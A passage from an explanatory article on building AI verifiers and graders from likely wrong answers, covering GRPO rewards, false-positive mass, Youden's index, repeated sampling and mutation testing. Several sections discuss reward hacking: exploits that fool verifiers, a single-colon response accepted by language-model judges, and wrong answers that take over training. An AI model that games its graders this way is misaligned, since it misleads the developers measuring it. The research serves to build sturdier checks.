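# Designing verifiers around likely wrong answers

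## What a verifier is, and two ways to build one

A verifier is a procedure that takes the output of an AI model and either accepts or rejects it. Examples include a script that compares a model's final answer with an answer key, a suite of tests that runs a program the model has written, and a second language model that reads an essay and returns a verdict. Developers use verifiers in training, where each verdict becomes a reward that changes the model, and in evaluation, where the verdicts add up to a score and verifiers are usually called "graders". Developers build most verifiers by describing a correct output and checking for a match. They can instead start with the wrong answers a model is most likely to give and build the verifier to reject every one of them. This takes more work, and results so far are mixed on whether it produces better rewards and more accurate scores.

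The policy is the model being trained or tested. The term comes from reinforcement learning and implies a view of the model as a probability distribution, where each possible output for a given prompt has some probability and running the model draws one of them. The reference answer is the known correct answer or program, which papers on code also call the "gold patch". A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects.

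Avoiding just one of these errors is trivial. Brown University's notes for a programming course give the example of an empty test suite, which is "correct" because it never rejects a right program, but is useless. A verifier needs discriminating power, the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. This power is always relative to a stated set of outputs, because a suite that rejects every wrong program in one collection may accept most of the wrong programs in another.

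*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers by what they compare an output with. Answer matchers extract the final answer from a response, standardize its format and compare it with the reference, using string rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. Their usual error is the false negative, as when a string comparison rejects 0.5 because the reference is 1/2. Executed tests run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. False positives are more common with these tests, because a suite catches an error only if one of its inputs triggers it. Language-model judges read the output, with or without a reference, and can handle tasks that have no single right form of answer. They cost more, their verdicts vary from run to run, and they are biased towards acceptance, to the point that researchers have got judges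 to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

There are many exceptions. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a deliberately lax answer matcher that takes the first number in a response as the answer, so it passes a response that mentions the right value first and then gives a wrong final answer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family.

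### From acceptance to training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier's acceptances to change the model. The developer samples several outputs to one prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and a training algorithm raises the probability of some outputs and lowers that of others. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, compares the outputs within each group. Each output gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two outputs of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted output has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If all eight pass, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because the formula uses only the verifier's rewards, a false positive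 gets the same advantage as a correct answer in the same group. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time it turns up, so the error does not average out over training as random noise would.

### Reference-first and failure-first design

Reference-first design builds the verifier from the right answer or the specification, without a list of failures. It is the default because a right answer is often available, and one is enough to start. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends that developers write a reference solution for each task and check that it passes all the graders. This proves that the task is solvable and that the graders work as configured. For code, developers can also produce tests in bulk by generating inputs, running the reference program on them, and recording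 its outputs.

The fact that a reference solution passes a verifier is no evidence that a wrong output would fail. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, train a model to write tests and warn that rewarding it only for tests that agree with the reference program encourages trivial ones. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, complain that when tests are generated in bulk, many probe the same failure, so the suite becomes slower to run without becoming much stricter.

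Failure-first design begins with a failure list, a set of wrong outputs, and the verifier is unfinished until it rejects them all. Software testers have long worked this way. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international certification body for testers, describes "fault attacks", in which the tester writes or acquires a list of possible errors and designs tests to expose them. The syllabus presents this as a complement to testing from the specification, but the two overlap, since testers who work from a specification pay special attention to boundary values because developers tend to make mistakes there. Programming contests have a similar custom. Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, a specification for contest problems, has folders for example solutions that give wrong answers, run too slowly or crash, and a program in the wrong-answer folder must fail at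 least one test. These folders are optional, although every problem must include at least one correct solution.

As a procedure, failure-first design runs like this:

1. Collect wrong outputs for the task, ideally by sampling the policy many times.
2. Group the outputs that make the same mistake.
3. Rank the groups by how often each mistake turns up.
4. Write a check for each group, beginning with the most frequent.
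5. Run the verifier on every listed failure and confirm that it rejects each one.
6. Run it on the reference answer, and on correct answers that look different from the reference, and confirm that they all pass.
7. Draw fresh outputs from the policy and go round again.

The first step, collecting wrong outputs, is harder than it looks because it requires some way other than the verifier under construction to tell that they are wrong. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, have a language model write faulty programs and keep those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others. This yields useful near misses, but it discards wrong programs that pass every existing test, which are the false positives that the new tests most need to catch. The new tests may still catch such a program if it shares a fault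 with one that was kept. The study of leaky suites avoids this problem with a second, stricter check. Its static audit samples 16 programs per task from the policy before training and flags those that pass the original tests (about three per task) but fail a separate suite of about a hundred tests.

Outputs with the same mistake can be hard to group because they often look nothing alike. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2024) studied the example tests that students write before they start on a programming exercise. A student who thinks the median is the middle element of the unsorted list may write that the median of [1, 3, 2] is 3, or that the median of [4, 678, 0, 99, 3] is 0. "The median of [1, 2] is 1" and "the median of [1, 2] is 2" differ by only one character but come from different misreadings. Automatic clusters based on edit distance agreed poorly with clusters that experts had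 made by hand, scoring 0.41 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two experts took a month to cluster 277 examples by hand.

Whole programs are easier to sort, because one can run them all on the same tests and compare which tests each program passes and fails. Zhang and colleagues do this and keep one program for each pattern of results. This loses the ranking in step 3, because an error the model makes half the time now counts the same as one it made once. Xu and colleagues preserve frequency without ranking anything. They draw wrong programs from a buffer of the policy's recent outputs, where common errors come up more often.

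### A worked example: the median of a list

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. A tester working from the reference writes one obvious test, that the median of [1, 2, 3] is 2. The correct program passes, but so do three wrong ones: one that doesn't sort the list, one that returns the upper of the two middle values when the length is even, and one that returns the mean.

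| Program | [1, 2, 3], expected 2 | [3, 1, 2], expected 2 | [1, 2, 3, 4], expected 2.5 | [1, 2, 9], expected 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Forgets to sort | 2 | **1** | 2.5 | 2 |
| Upper middle value | 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | **4** |

Bold marks the values that get a program rejected. Adding [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3, 4] extends the suite to unsorted input and even length, but a program that returns the mean still passes all three tests, because the numbers in each list are evenly spaced and the mean equals the median. Ten more lists of that kind wouldn't catch it either. A lopsided list such as [1, 2, 9] would, and a tester who already has "returns the mean" on the failure list knows to look for one.

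The choice of tests affects training through the advantages GRPO computes. If the policy writes eight programs, five right and one of each of the three wrong kinds, all eight pass the single test, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. With the first three tests, six pass, and the wrong program that returns the mean gets the same advantage as the five right ones, +0.58. With all four tests, the right programs get +0.77 and the three wrong ones get −1.29.

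The example slightly overstates the benefit of failure-first design. A tester who ran the reference program on a hundred random lists would almost certainly reject all three wrong programs without thinking of any of them first. A failure list is worth writing when the errors occur on inputs that random generation seldom produces.

Step 6 matters even in a task this small. A correct program may return 2.0 where the reference returns 2, or find the middle value without sorting, and a careless check could reject either. If the task statement only says "return the median", some programmers will deliberately take the upper middle value of an even-length list, and the test on [1, 2, 3, 4] will reject a defensible reading of the task. The fix is to make the task statement more specific. *Making Hay from Wheats* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2022), which also uses the median to explain its method,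 handles such cases by keeping several correct programs. If some of them pass an example and others fail it, the example tests behaviour the task never specified.

### Where the failure list comes from

The most direct way to build a failure list is to sample the policy repeatedly and keep the wrong answers. Sampling other models as well adds variety, but the list then no longer describes any one policy. Ruan and colleagues, for example, use 64 programs per problem, eight from each of eight open models. Failure lists can also consist of mutants, which are copies of a correct program or output deliberately changed to be wrong. Software engineers have long scored test suites by the share of mutants they reject. Ray applies the idea to other kinds of output, for instance by adding a contradictory final answer to a response or duplicating a key in a structured tool call.

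In a deliberate search, an attacker, human or automatic, keeps trying until the verifier accepts a wrong output, which is then called an exploit. Ray's search loop keeps each wrong output that a faulty verifier accepts and alters it to find more. The remaining source of wrong answers is past failures. Anthropic's guide recommends looking in the bug tracker and the support queue, and describes 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures as a good start.

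The phrase "most probable wrong answers" strictly describes only samples from the policy, where the share of samples that contain an error estimates the probability that the policy makes it. A mutant may contain a mistake that no model ever makes. Past failures were probable for an earlier model, or for people. An exploit may be very improbable when it is discovered, but that is no reason to leave it off the list if the verifier is to supply rewards, because training will make the exploit more probable once the policy happens to produce it.

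### Reasons for doubt

A failure list may be incomplete, and sampling from the policy only partly fixes this. An error that the policy makes 5% of the time has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples and a 96% chance in 64. For an error it makes 1% of the time, the chances are 15% and 47%, yet a training run that draws hundreds of outputs for the task will very probably include it. Lists from expert guesswork can be much less complete. In the 2022 study, Prasad and colleagues compared the wrong programs that course staff had written for two assignments with the mistakes in a sample of 237 student examples. The staff had anticipated only three of the 28 distinct misconceptions in the students' work, even though they had refined their programs over several years. They had also predicted nine misconceptions that never appeared in the sample, though these might have appeared in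 a larger one. The study looked at students rather than language models.

The policy also changes, especially when the verifier is training it, so a fixed list of likely errors can go stale. Human testers face a mild form of this problem. ISTQB notes that checklist entries become less effective as developers learn to avoid the same errors, and advises regular updates. Xu and colleagues rebuild their list continuously, discarding any program older than a set number of training steps. It is hard to say how fast a fixed list goes stale. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without a reference answer, correctly rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. However, they measured this outside reinforcement learning, and they treat the extension to verifiers with a reference answer as a hypothesis.

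Each added check increases the risk of rejecting right answers, because it may require something the task doesn't. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), some generated tests exposed wrong programs but also gave verified-correct ones inputs outside the specification. Known correct solutions serve as controls for catching such tests. Ruan and colleagues use a cruder safeguard, deleting any test that fewer than 10% of their sampled programs pass because they assume the test is probably wrong. On a hard problem that few models solve, this rule could delete a good test. Controls can mislead too, since better tests reveal bugs in some programs labeled "correct". When the generated tests reject too many supposedly correct solutions, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* drops the problem from the dataset, because the tests may be wrong or the solutions may all share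 a bug, and a simple threshold cannot determine which.

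## Why a check's value depends on which wrong answers arrive

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson argued that nobody can choose a good statistical test by looking only at the hypothesis being tested. That hypothesis determines how often the test raises a false alarm. The test's power, the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when a specific alternative is true, can't be calculated without specifying that alternative. Suppose a coin fails a fairness test if 100 tosses produce 59 or more heads. A fair coin fails about 4% of the time. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time fails with probability 62%, but an equally unfair coin that lands heads 40% of the time fails only about once in ten thousand runs of the test.

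If we treat a verifier as a statistical test, the hypothesis is that an output is right, and the alternatives are the wrong outputs. A false alarm is then a false negative, where the verifier rejects a right output. In the median example, the correct program passes the tests on both [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 9], but only the second test has any power against the program that returns the mean, because the mean and median of [1, 2, 3] are both 2.

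The value of a few verifiers doesn't depend on which wrong answers arrive, because they reject all of them. A multiple-choice key with one correct letter rejects every other letter. Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) makes a similar point about proof checkers, whose soundness limits false acceptances no matter how the prover was chosen. But Gupta and Joshi point out that a valid proof may establish a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended problem. Test suites and language-model judges have no such soundness guarantee, so their power to catch errors depends on which wrong outputs they receive.

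### The chance that an accepted answer is right

Let π be the share of a policy's outputs that are right, T the verifier's true positive rate (the share of right outputs it accepts) and F its false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs it accepts). Bayes' rule then gives

P(right | accepted) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If a policy is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and half the wrong ones, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%.

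F depends on the policy as well as the verifier, because it is an average over wrong outputs, weighted by how often the policy produces each one. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) gives every wrong output its own probability of acceptance and says developers must estimate these probabilities from the policy's errors.

The same verifier can have very different false positive rates on different models' answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. It used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger suite, HumanEval+, to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, this false positive rate rose with accuracy, with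 a rank correlation of 0.97. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar pattern with language models as verifiers. It suggests this happens because weak models contradict themselves and make other surface errors, while strong models carry an early mistake through consistently and arrive at a well-structured wrong answer.

The programs came from an earlier study, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). It reports what sounds like the opposite finding, that among programs that pass the original tests, those written by weaker models are more likely to be wrong. Bayes' rule allows both findings, because Iyengar measures how many wrong programs pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure how many passing programs are wrong. Suppose Vicuna were right 5% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, and the tests accepted every right program. With false positive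 rates of 1.5% and 31%, Vicuna's accepted programs would be right 78% of the time and GPT-4o's 95%.

If a verifier gives a score instead of a verdict, resetting its threshold for each model removes part of the effect. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker Llama model using 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did, about what chance would give. A test suite has no threshold to reset, so a developer who changes the policy has to measure the suite's errors again.

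### Wrongly paid reward

In training, the cost of false positives depends on how much reward they collect. The wrongly paid reward is

W = Σ p(y) · v(y), summed over all wrong outputs y

where p(y) is the policy's probability of producing y and v(y) is the verifier's probability of accepting it. Dividing W by the total reward paid gives the false-positive mass, the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong. It equals one minus the probability from Bayes' rule.

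An error adds to W only if the policy makes it and the verifier accepts it, so even a common mistake adds nothing if the verifier already rejects it. A tester who ranks a list of failures by frequency should therefore first cross out the ones the existing checks catch.

In a hypothetical example, a policy answers correctly 40% of the time and makes three kinds of error.

| Output | Share of outputs | First check | Second check |
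|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40% | accepts | accepts |
| Wrong answer A | 30% | accepts | rejects |
| Wrong answer B | 20% | rejects | rejects |
| Wrong answer C | 10% | rejects | accepts |
| False-positive mass | | 43% | 20% |

The first check accepts 70% of outputs, and 30 of those 70 percentage points are error A. The second accepts 50%, of which 10 points are error C. A score that counted only the kinds of error rejected would be the same for both checks, because each rejects two of the three.

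The policy then trains on these rewards with an exponential-weights update, which multiplies each output's probability by e^(η × reward), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With η = 1 and the first check, one step raises the right answer from 40% to 49% and A from 30% to 37%. Both earn full reward, so they stay in the ratio 4 to 3 while B and C shrink toward zero, and the policy ends up right 57% of the time. With the second check, the right answer and C stay in the ratio 4 to 1, so the policy ends up right 80% of the time.

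So far the share of errors at the start has predicted the result exactly, but it no longer does if the second check also rejects one right answer in ten at random. A right answer then gets an average reward of 0.9 while C still gets 1, so the ratio of C's probability to the right answer's grows by about 10.5% with every step. Accuracy climbs to 71% after four steps and then falls. C becomes more likely than the right answer at step 14, and by step 50 the policy is right less than 3% of the time. C was the rarest error at the start, so a failure list ranked by frequency would have put it last.

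The takeover depends on the rejections being random. If the check always rejects the same tenth of right answers, perhaps those written as fractions, the policy drops that form and keeps the other nine tenths, which earn full reward, the same as C. Accuracy then settles at 78%. A penalty for moving away from the starting model (a KL penalty, which many developers use) also limits the damage. In this example, a penalty weight of 0.1 holds accuracy at 60%, the level the policy would reach after ten update steps without the penalty.

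*Odds Law* proposes a stricter standard for verifiers under this kind of pressure, the highest acceptance rate a generator could achieve by producing only wrong outputs. Both checks in the example score 100%, the worst possible value, because each always accepts some wrong answer. This standard would have flagged C, but it can't separate the two original checks, even though one left the policy much more accurate than the other. It also doesn't account for whether the policy can find the error, which matters because an update that multiplies probabilities can't raise one that starts at zero.

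The ties in the example come from the exponential-weights update and may not persist under GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO mathematically by grouping outputs into "modes", recurring ways of answering a prompt. In its equations, when several modes earn the same reward, the one that was most probable at the start eventually displaces the rest. Under the first check, the right answer, at 40%, would then displace A, at 30%. But if the right answers came from two different methods at 20% each, A would displace both.

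### Youden's index and the direction of learning

Youden's index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, T − F. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A perfect verifier has J = 1, one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones has a negative J.

The index appears in training because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Right outputs earn T on average and wrong ones earn F. Whatever both kinds earn alike cancels out, and only the gap between them, J, pushes the policy in either direction. Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for p, the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer to a prompt:

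dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. When J is zero, the policy drifts at random. The paper's title refers to its main prediction, that errors in a verifier with positive J change the rate of learning but not the policy's fate.

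To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python tasks with GRPO, using groups of eight outputs and no KL penalty. They treated a full test suite's verdicts as correct and randomly flipped them at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation tasks on its first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
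|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The experiments clearly show the predicted boundary at J = 0, and even a slightly negative J destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The evidence on final accuracy is weaker, because the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open where they would have ended. Even if the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, slower learning means lower accuracy for a developer with a fixed budget.

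A positive J doesn't guarantee success either. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which other researchers flipped the rewards for a random share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 76% when none were. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

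Rad and colleagues also conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J, because the two verifiers with J = 0.3 left the policy at 14.6% and 16.0%. They connect this to their result that, late in training, the error rate falls as 1/t² if the verifier has no false negatives and as 1/t if it has some. By that result, the verifier with only false positives should have done better, but it did worse.

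The main equation explains the gap better. Learning speed depends on J/σ, and when most answers are wrong, a verifier that rarely gives rewards has the smaller σ. If all tasks were equally hard, a policy with 12.8% accuracy should learn more than twice as fast from the verifier with only false negatives in very large groups, and about 1.25 times as fast in groups of eight. In the large-group equation, this advantage disappears at 50% accuracy and reverses above it. False positives may therefore slow learning more than false negatives only while a policy fails most of its tasks, at least when errors are random.

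These experiments rely on the assumption that every wrong program has the same chance of passing, so the policy can't raise F by changing which mistakes it makes. In the three-error example, the policy's mix of mistakes does affect F. The second check, which includes random rejections, starts with T = 0.9 and F = 0.17, so J is 0.73. As errors A and B disappear, C makes up more of the remaining errors and F rises. J reaches zero just before step four, when accuracy peaks, and then falls towards −0.1. The sign of J correctly shows whether accuracy is rising or falling at every moment, as Rad and colleagues claim for their own equation, but J's starting value doesn't predict the outcome.

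In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors that depend on the output "systematic". They found that starting error rates did not predict the outcome of training with such errors. Zhang places leaky but usable test suites well above J = 0, but warns that averages hide the tasks where false positives concentrate.

### Sampling until something passes

Developers also use verifiers without any training, by sampling outputs from a fixed policy until one passes. Each attempt is a fresh draw, so the first output to pass is right with the probability that Bayes' rule gives, whether it came on the second attempt or the two-hundredth. More attempts only make it likelier that something passes. Iyengar writes the chance of submitting a right answer within N attempts as

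S = (πT/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts. In the three-error example, the first check gives 40% with one attempt, 52% with two and 57% with ten, and no budget raises it further. The second gives 40%, 60% and 80%.

These ceilings match the accuracies the policy reached in training, and *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves why. If each output always gets the same verdict, the best policy for the reward approaches the distribution of accepted outputs as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. Sampling until an output passes produces that same distribution. The accuracies no longer match when the second check randomly rejects a tenth of the right answers. Training then ends with C dominant, but repeated sampling still reaches 78%, because the policy never changes and a rare error stays rare. Ranking a failure list by frequency is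 therefore safer for a verifier that filters a fixed policy's outputs than for one that supplies rewards.

False negatives only lead to extra attempts when a sampler can keep trying, but when it has few attempts, they can make using a verifier worse than having none. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, where an agent solved 32.5% of issues with one attempt and no filter. Filtering that attempt through a language-model verifier cut the figure to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and the agent couldn't try again.

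Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. They again used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine which programs were correct. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones. One accepted program, on a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list, converted decimals to integers. The original tests contained only integers, so they could not catch that mistake.

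They then gave each right answer a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong answer that passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for sampling. Each draw on a given task is as good as the last, but tasks differ in difficulty. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where an output that passed was more likely to be wrong. For some models the false positives rose more slowly, and when the penalty was small, the best number of attempts was much higher.

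If the verifier gives scores, the developer can also try to remove the ceiling on accuracy by raising the threshold. Dorner and colleagues show that if some right answers outscore every wrong one, accuracy can reach 100%. Otherwise, as the threshold rises, accuracy approaches πr / (πr + 1 − π), where r is how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get a top score. For a policy that is right 40% of the time (π = 0.4), r = 9 gives a limit of 86%.

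A verifier's performance with few samples provably reveals almost nothing about its performance in the limit of many samples. On one grade-school mathematics question, several verifiers performed almost identically when choosing the best of up to three answers, then diverged as the number of answers grew. Performance depends on the common wrong answers when there are few samples, but on the highest-scoring wrong answers, however rare, when there are many.

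Running more checks on each answer also helps, but only to the extent that the checks fail on different answers. Han calculates a case in which half the answers are right, and each check accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks erred independently, an answer that passed five of them would be right 99.8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two verdicts on the same wrong answer, the figure is 95.3%, because the errors that pass the early checks are the most likely to pass the later ones. If some errors always pass, adding checks of the same kind can't raise accuracy above a fixed ceiling. In the three-error example, accuracy would still be 57% if the first check were repeated a thousand times.

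Iyengar found that replacing a single language-model judge's verdict with a majority vote helped on one benchmark but not on another. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of problems solved barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 samples per question, raised the share solved by 4.8 points. Majority voting amplifies the verdict most judges would already give, so it helps where a typical wrong answer fools only a few of them.

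## Software tests judged by planted faults

Developers need wrong programs to measure how often a test suite accepts them. Since the 1970s, software engineers have made such programs by planting small faults in working ones. This is the best-studied practice related to failure-first design, and the evidence on it includes hundreds of real bugs and six years of use at Google.

### How a test knows the right answer

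A test consists of an input and a way to tell whether the program's output is right, which testers call the oracle. A computer can generate millions of inputs, but it is hard to tell whether the resulting outputs are right. This difficulty is known as the oracle problem. A person can work out the expected outputs by hand, but this is slow. A test can check only that the program doesn't crash, which is easy but misses most errors. It can also check a relation between outputs, such as that shuffling a list leaves its median unchanged, or compare the output with that of a second program.

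Challen and Nordick (2025) note in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* that in ordinary software development, developers check the tests and the program against each other, and either may be wrong. In a programming exercise, by contrast, a reference solution determines the correct output for every input. The same is true of an AI training task with a reference program, so the remaining problem is choosing which inputs to test.

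Tests that have an oracle may not use it well. Many developers judge a test suite by its code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, which counts a line even if no test checks its result. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to plant faults instead.

### Planting faults

Mutation testing goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a `<` turned into `<=` or a deleted statement. The rules for making these changes are called mutation operators. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. The suite "kills" a mutant if any test fails, and the share of mutants it kills is its mutation score. Researchers now also use mutants to harden AI coding benchmarks and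 to train models that write tests.

Here is a version of the median program from the earlier example:

```
def median(xs):
    s = list(xs)
    s.sort()
    n = len(s)
    m = n // 2
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

Suppose a tool makes one change at a time by swapping an arithmetic or comparison operator for another, changing a number by one, or deleting a statement. Deleting `s.sort()` produces the program that doesn't sort. Changing `m - 1` to `m - 0` produces the one that returns the upper middle value. Tests on [1, 2, 3], [3, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] kill every mutant except the one that replaces `== 1` with `>= 1`. No test can kill that mutant because the remainder after division by 2 is never more than 1, so the changed program is still correct.

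The suite therefore has the highest mutation score it could have, yet the program that returns the mean passes all four tests. No single change of these kinds turns the reference into that program, so nothing prompted the tester to add a lopsided list.

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions to rule out such cases. The first is that programmers are competent. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume that the programmer understands the task well, so a program that isn't right is at least "close" to right. The second is the coupling effect, the claim by DeMillo and colleagues that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones. If both hold, a suite that kills small mutants should catch most of the mistakes programmers make.

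Whether a language model counts as a competent programmer in this sense depends on the task. Iyengar's results suggest that it often does on the short functions of HumanEval, since many of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests and so failed only on unusual inputs. Results were worse on a larger task. In *EduPluginBench*, Kadir (2026) had two current coding models write 600 plugins for educational software. Only half of the outputs could be parsed, and none passed the first stage of checks. In an earlier batch of 540, about a fifth passed that stage after limited repairs. A mutant is a poor model of output like this because it is right everywhere except in one place. Competence also includes understanding the task, and a model that misreads a prompt may write a correct program for a different problem.

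### Mutants that are still correct

A mutant that behaves exactly like the original, such as the one with `>= 1`, is an equivalent mutant. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) points out that no algorithm can identify all of them. Equivalent mutants lower a suite's score without revealing a weakness in its tests. They would do more damage on a failure list, because any test that rejects an equivalent mutant also rejects the reference.

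Researchers who only want to compare suites on the same mutants can leave equivalent mutants in, since they lower every suite's score equally. Papadakis and colleagues used a large pool of tests to identify likely equivalents, a method that can misclassify a mutant that is wrong only on an input no test includes. Working developers also face a wider class of mutants that a test could kill but that aren't worth the trouble, such as a changed logging message. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* (2018), by several of the researchers behind the Google study, suggests that killing every mutant is neither practical nor desirable.

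### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest early test of the coupling effect on real bugs. The researchers collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, together with the tests that exposed each bug. They planted about 230,000 mutants in the fixed programs and ran the developers' test suites with and without each bug-exposing test. They counted a bug as coupled to a mutant if adding the bug-exposing test killed that mutant when the rest of the suite had missed it.

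By this measure, 73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant. Coverage explains part of this, because a test that executes new lines tends to kill the mutants on those lines. Among the 258 bug-exposing tests that executed no new lines, 59% still killed at least one extra mutant, and the average gain was two mutants per test.

The other 95 bugs had no matching mutant. Just and colleagues inspected them by hand and concluded that stronger or additional mutation operators could cover 32 of them. They saw no suitable operator for the remaining 63, about one bug in six overall. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or incomplete algorithm, and the fix was to rewrite or modify it.

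This is also a concern when applying mutants to language models, since a model that returns the mean instead of the median has chosen the wrong algorithm. The coupling rate for model-written programs depends on how often models make that kind of mistake, so it can't be determined from bugs in mature code written by people.

Just and colleagues also asked whether suites with higher mutation scores catch more real bugs. They generated 35,141 suites with automatic tools and, for each bug, compared the suites that caught it with those that missed it. To remove the effect of coverage, they counted only mutants on lines that both suites in a comparison executed. For 182 of the 194 bugs the researchers could analyse, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores.

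They didn't control for the number of tests, which Papadakis and colleagues argued explains most of the relationship. A suite with more tests kills more mutants and also catches more bugs, even if the mutants and bugs are unrelated. To check, they took 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from four C programs, and assembled a large pool of developer-written and generated tests for each. They drew 10,000 random suites per bug and correlated mutation score with whether the suite caught the bug. When the suites varied in size, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. When all the suites were the same size, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

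One result from the same data favours mutants. When Papadakis and colleagues ranked suites of equal size by mutation score, the top tenth caught bugs more often than randomly chosen suites. Among bugs with a statistically significant difference, the average improvement was 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs. The improvement was not significant for 93 of the Java bugs and nine of the C bugs.

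Papadakis and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the large number of irrelevant mutants. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the bug, with a similarity of 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. But only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. A score that counts every mutant equally therefore depends mostly on mutants that have little to do with any given bug.

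#### The dispute over suite size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, reject controlling for test set size. Four of the eight authors had also worked on the 2014 study. Their first objection is that the experiment doesn't resemble real testing. Developers don't aim for a certain number of tests or draw them at random from a pool, and one "test" may check a single value while another checks a whole system.

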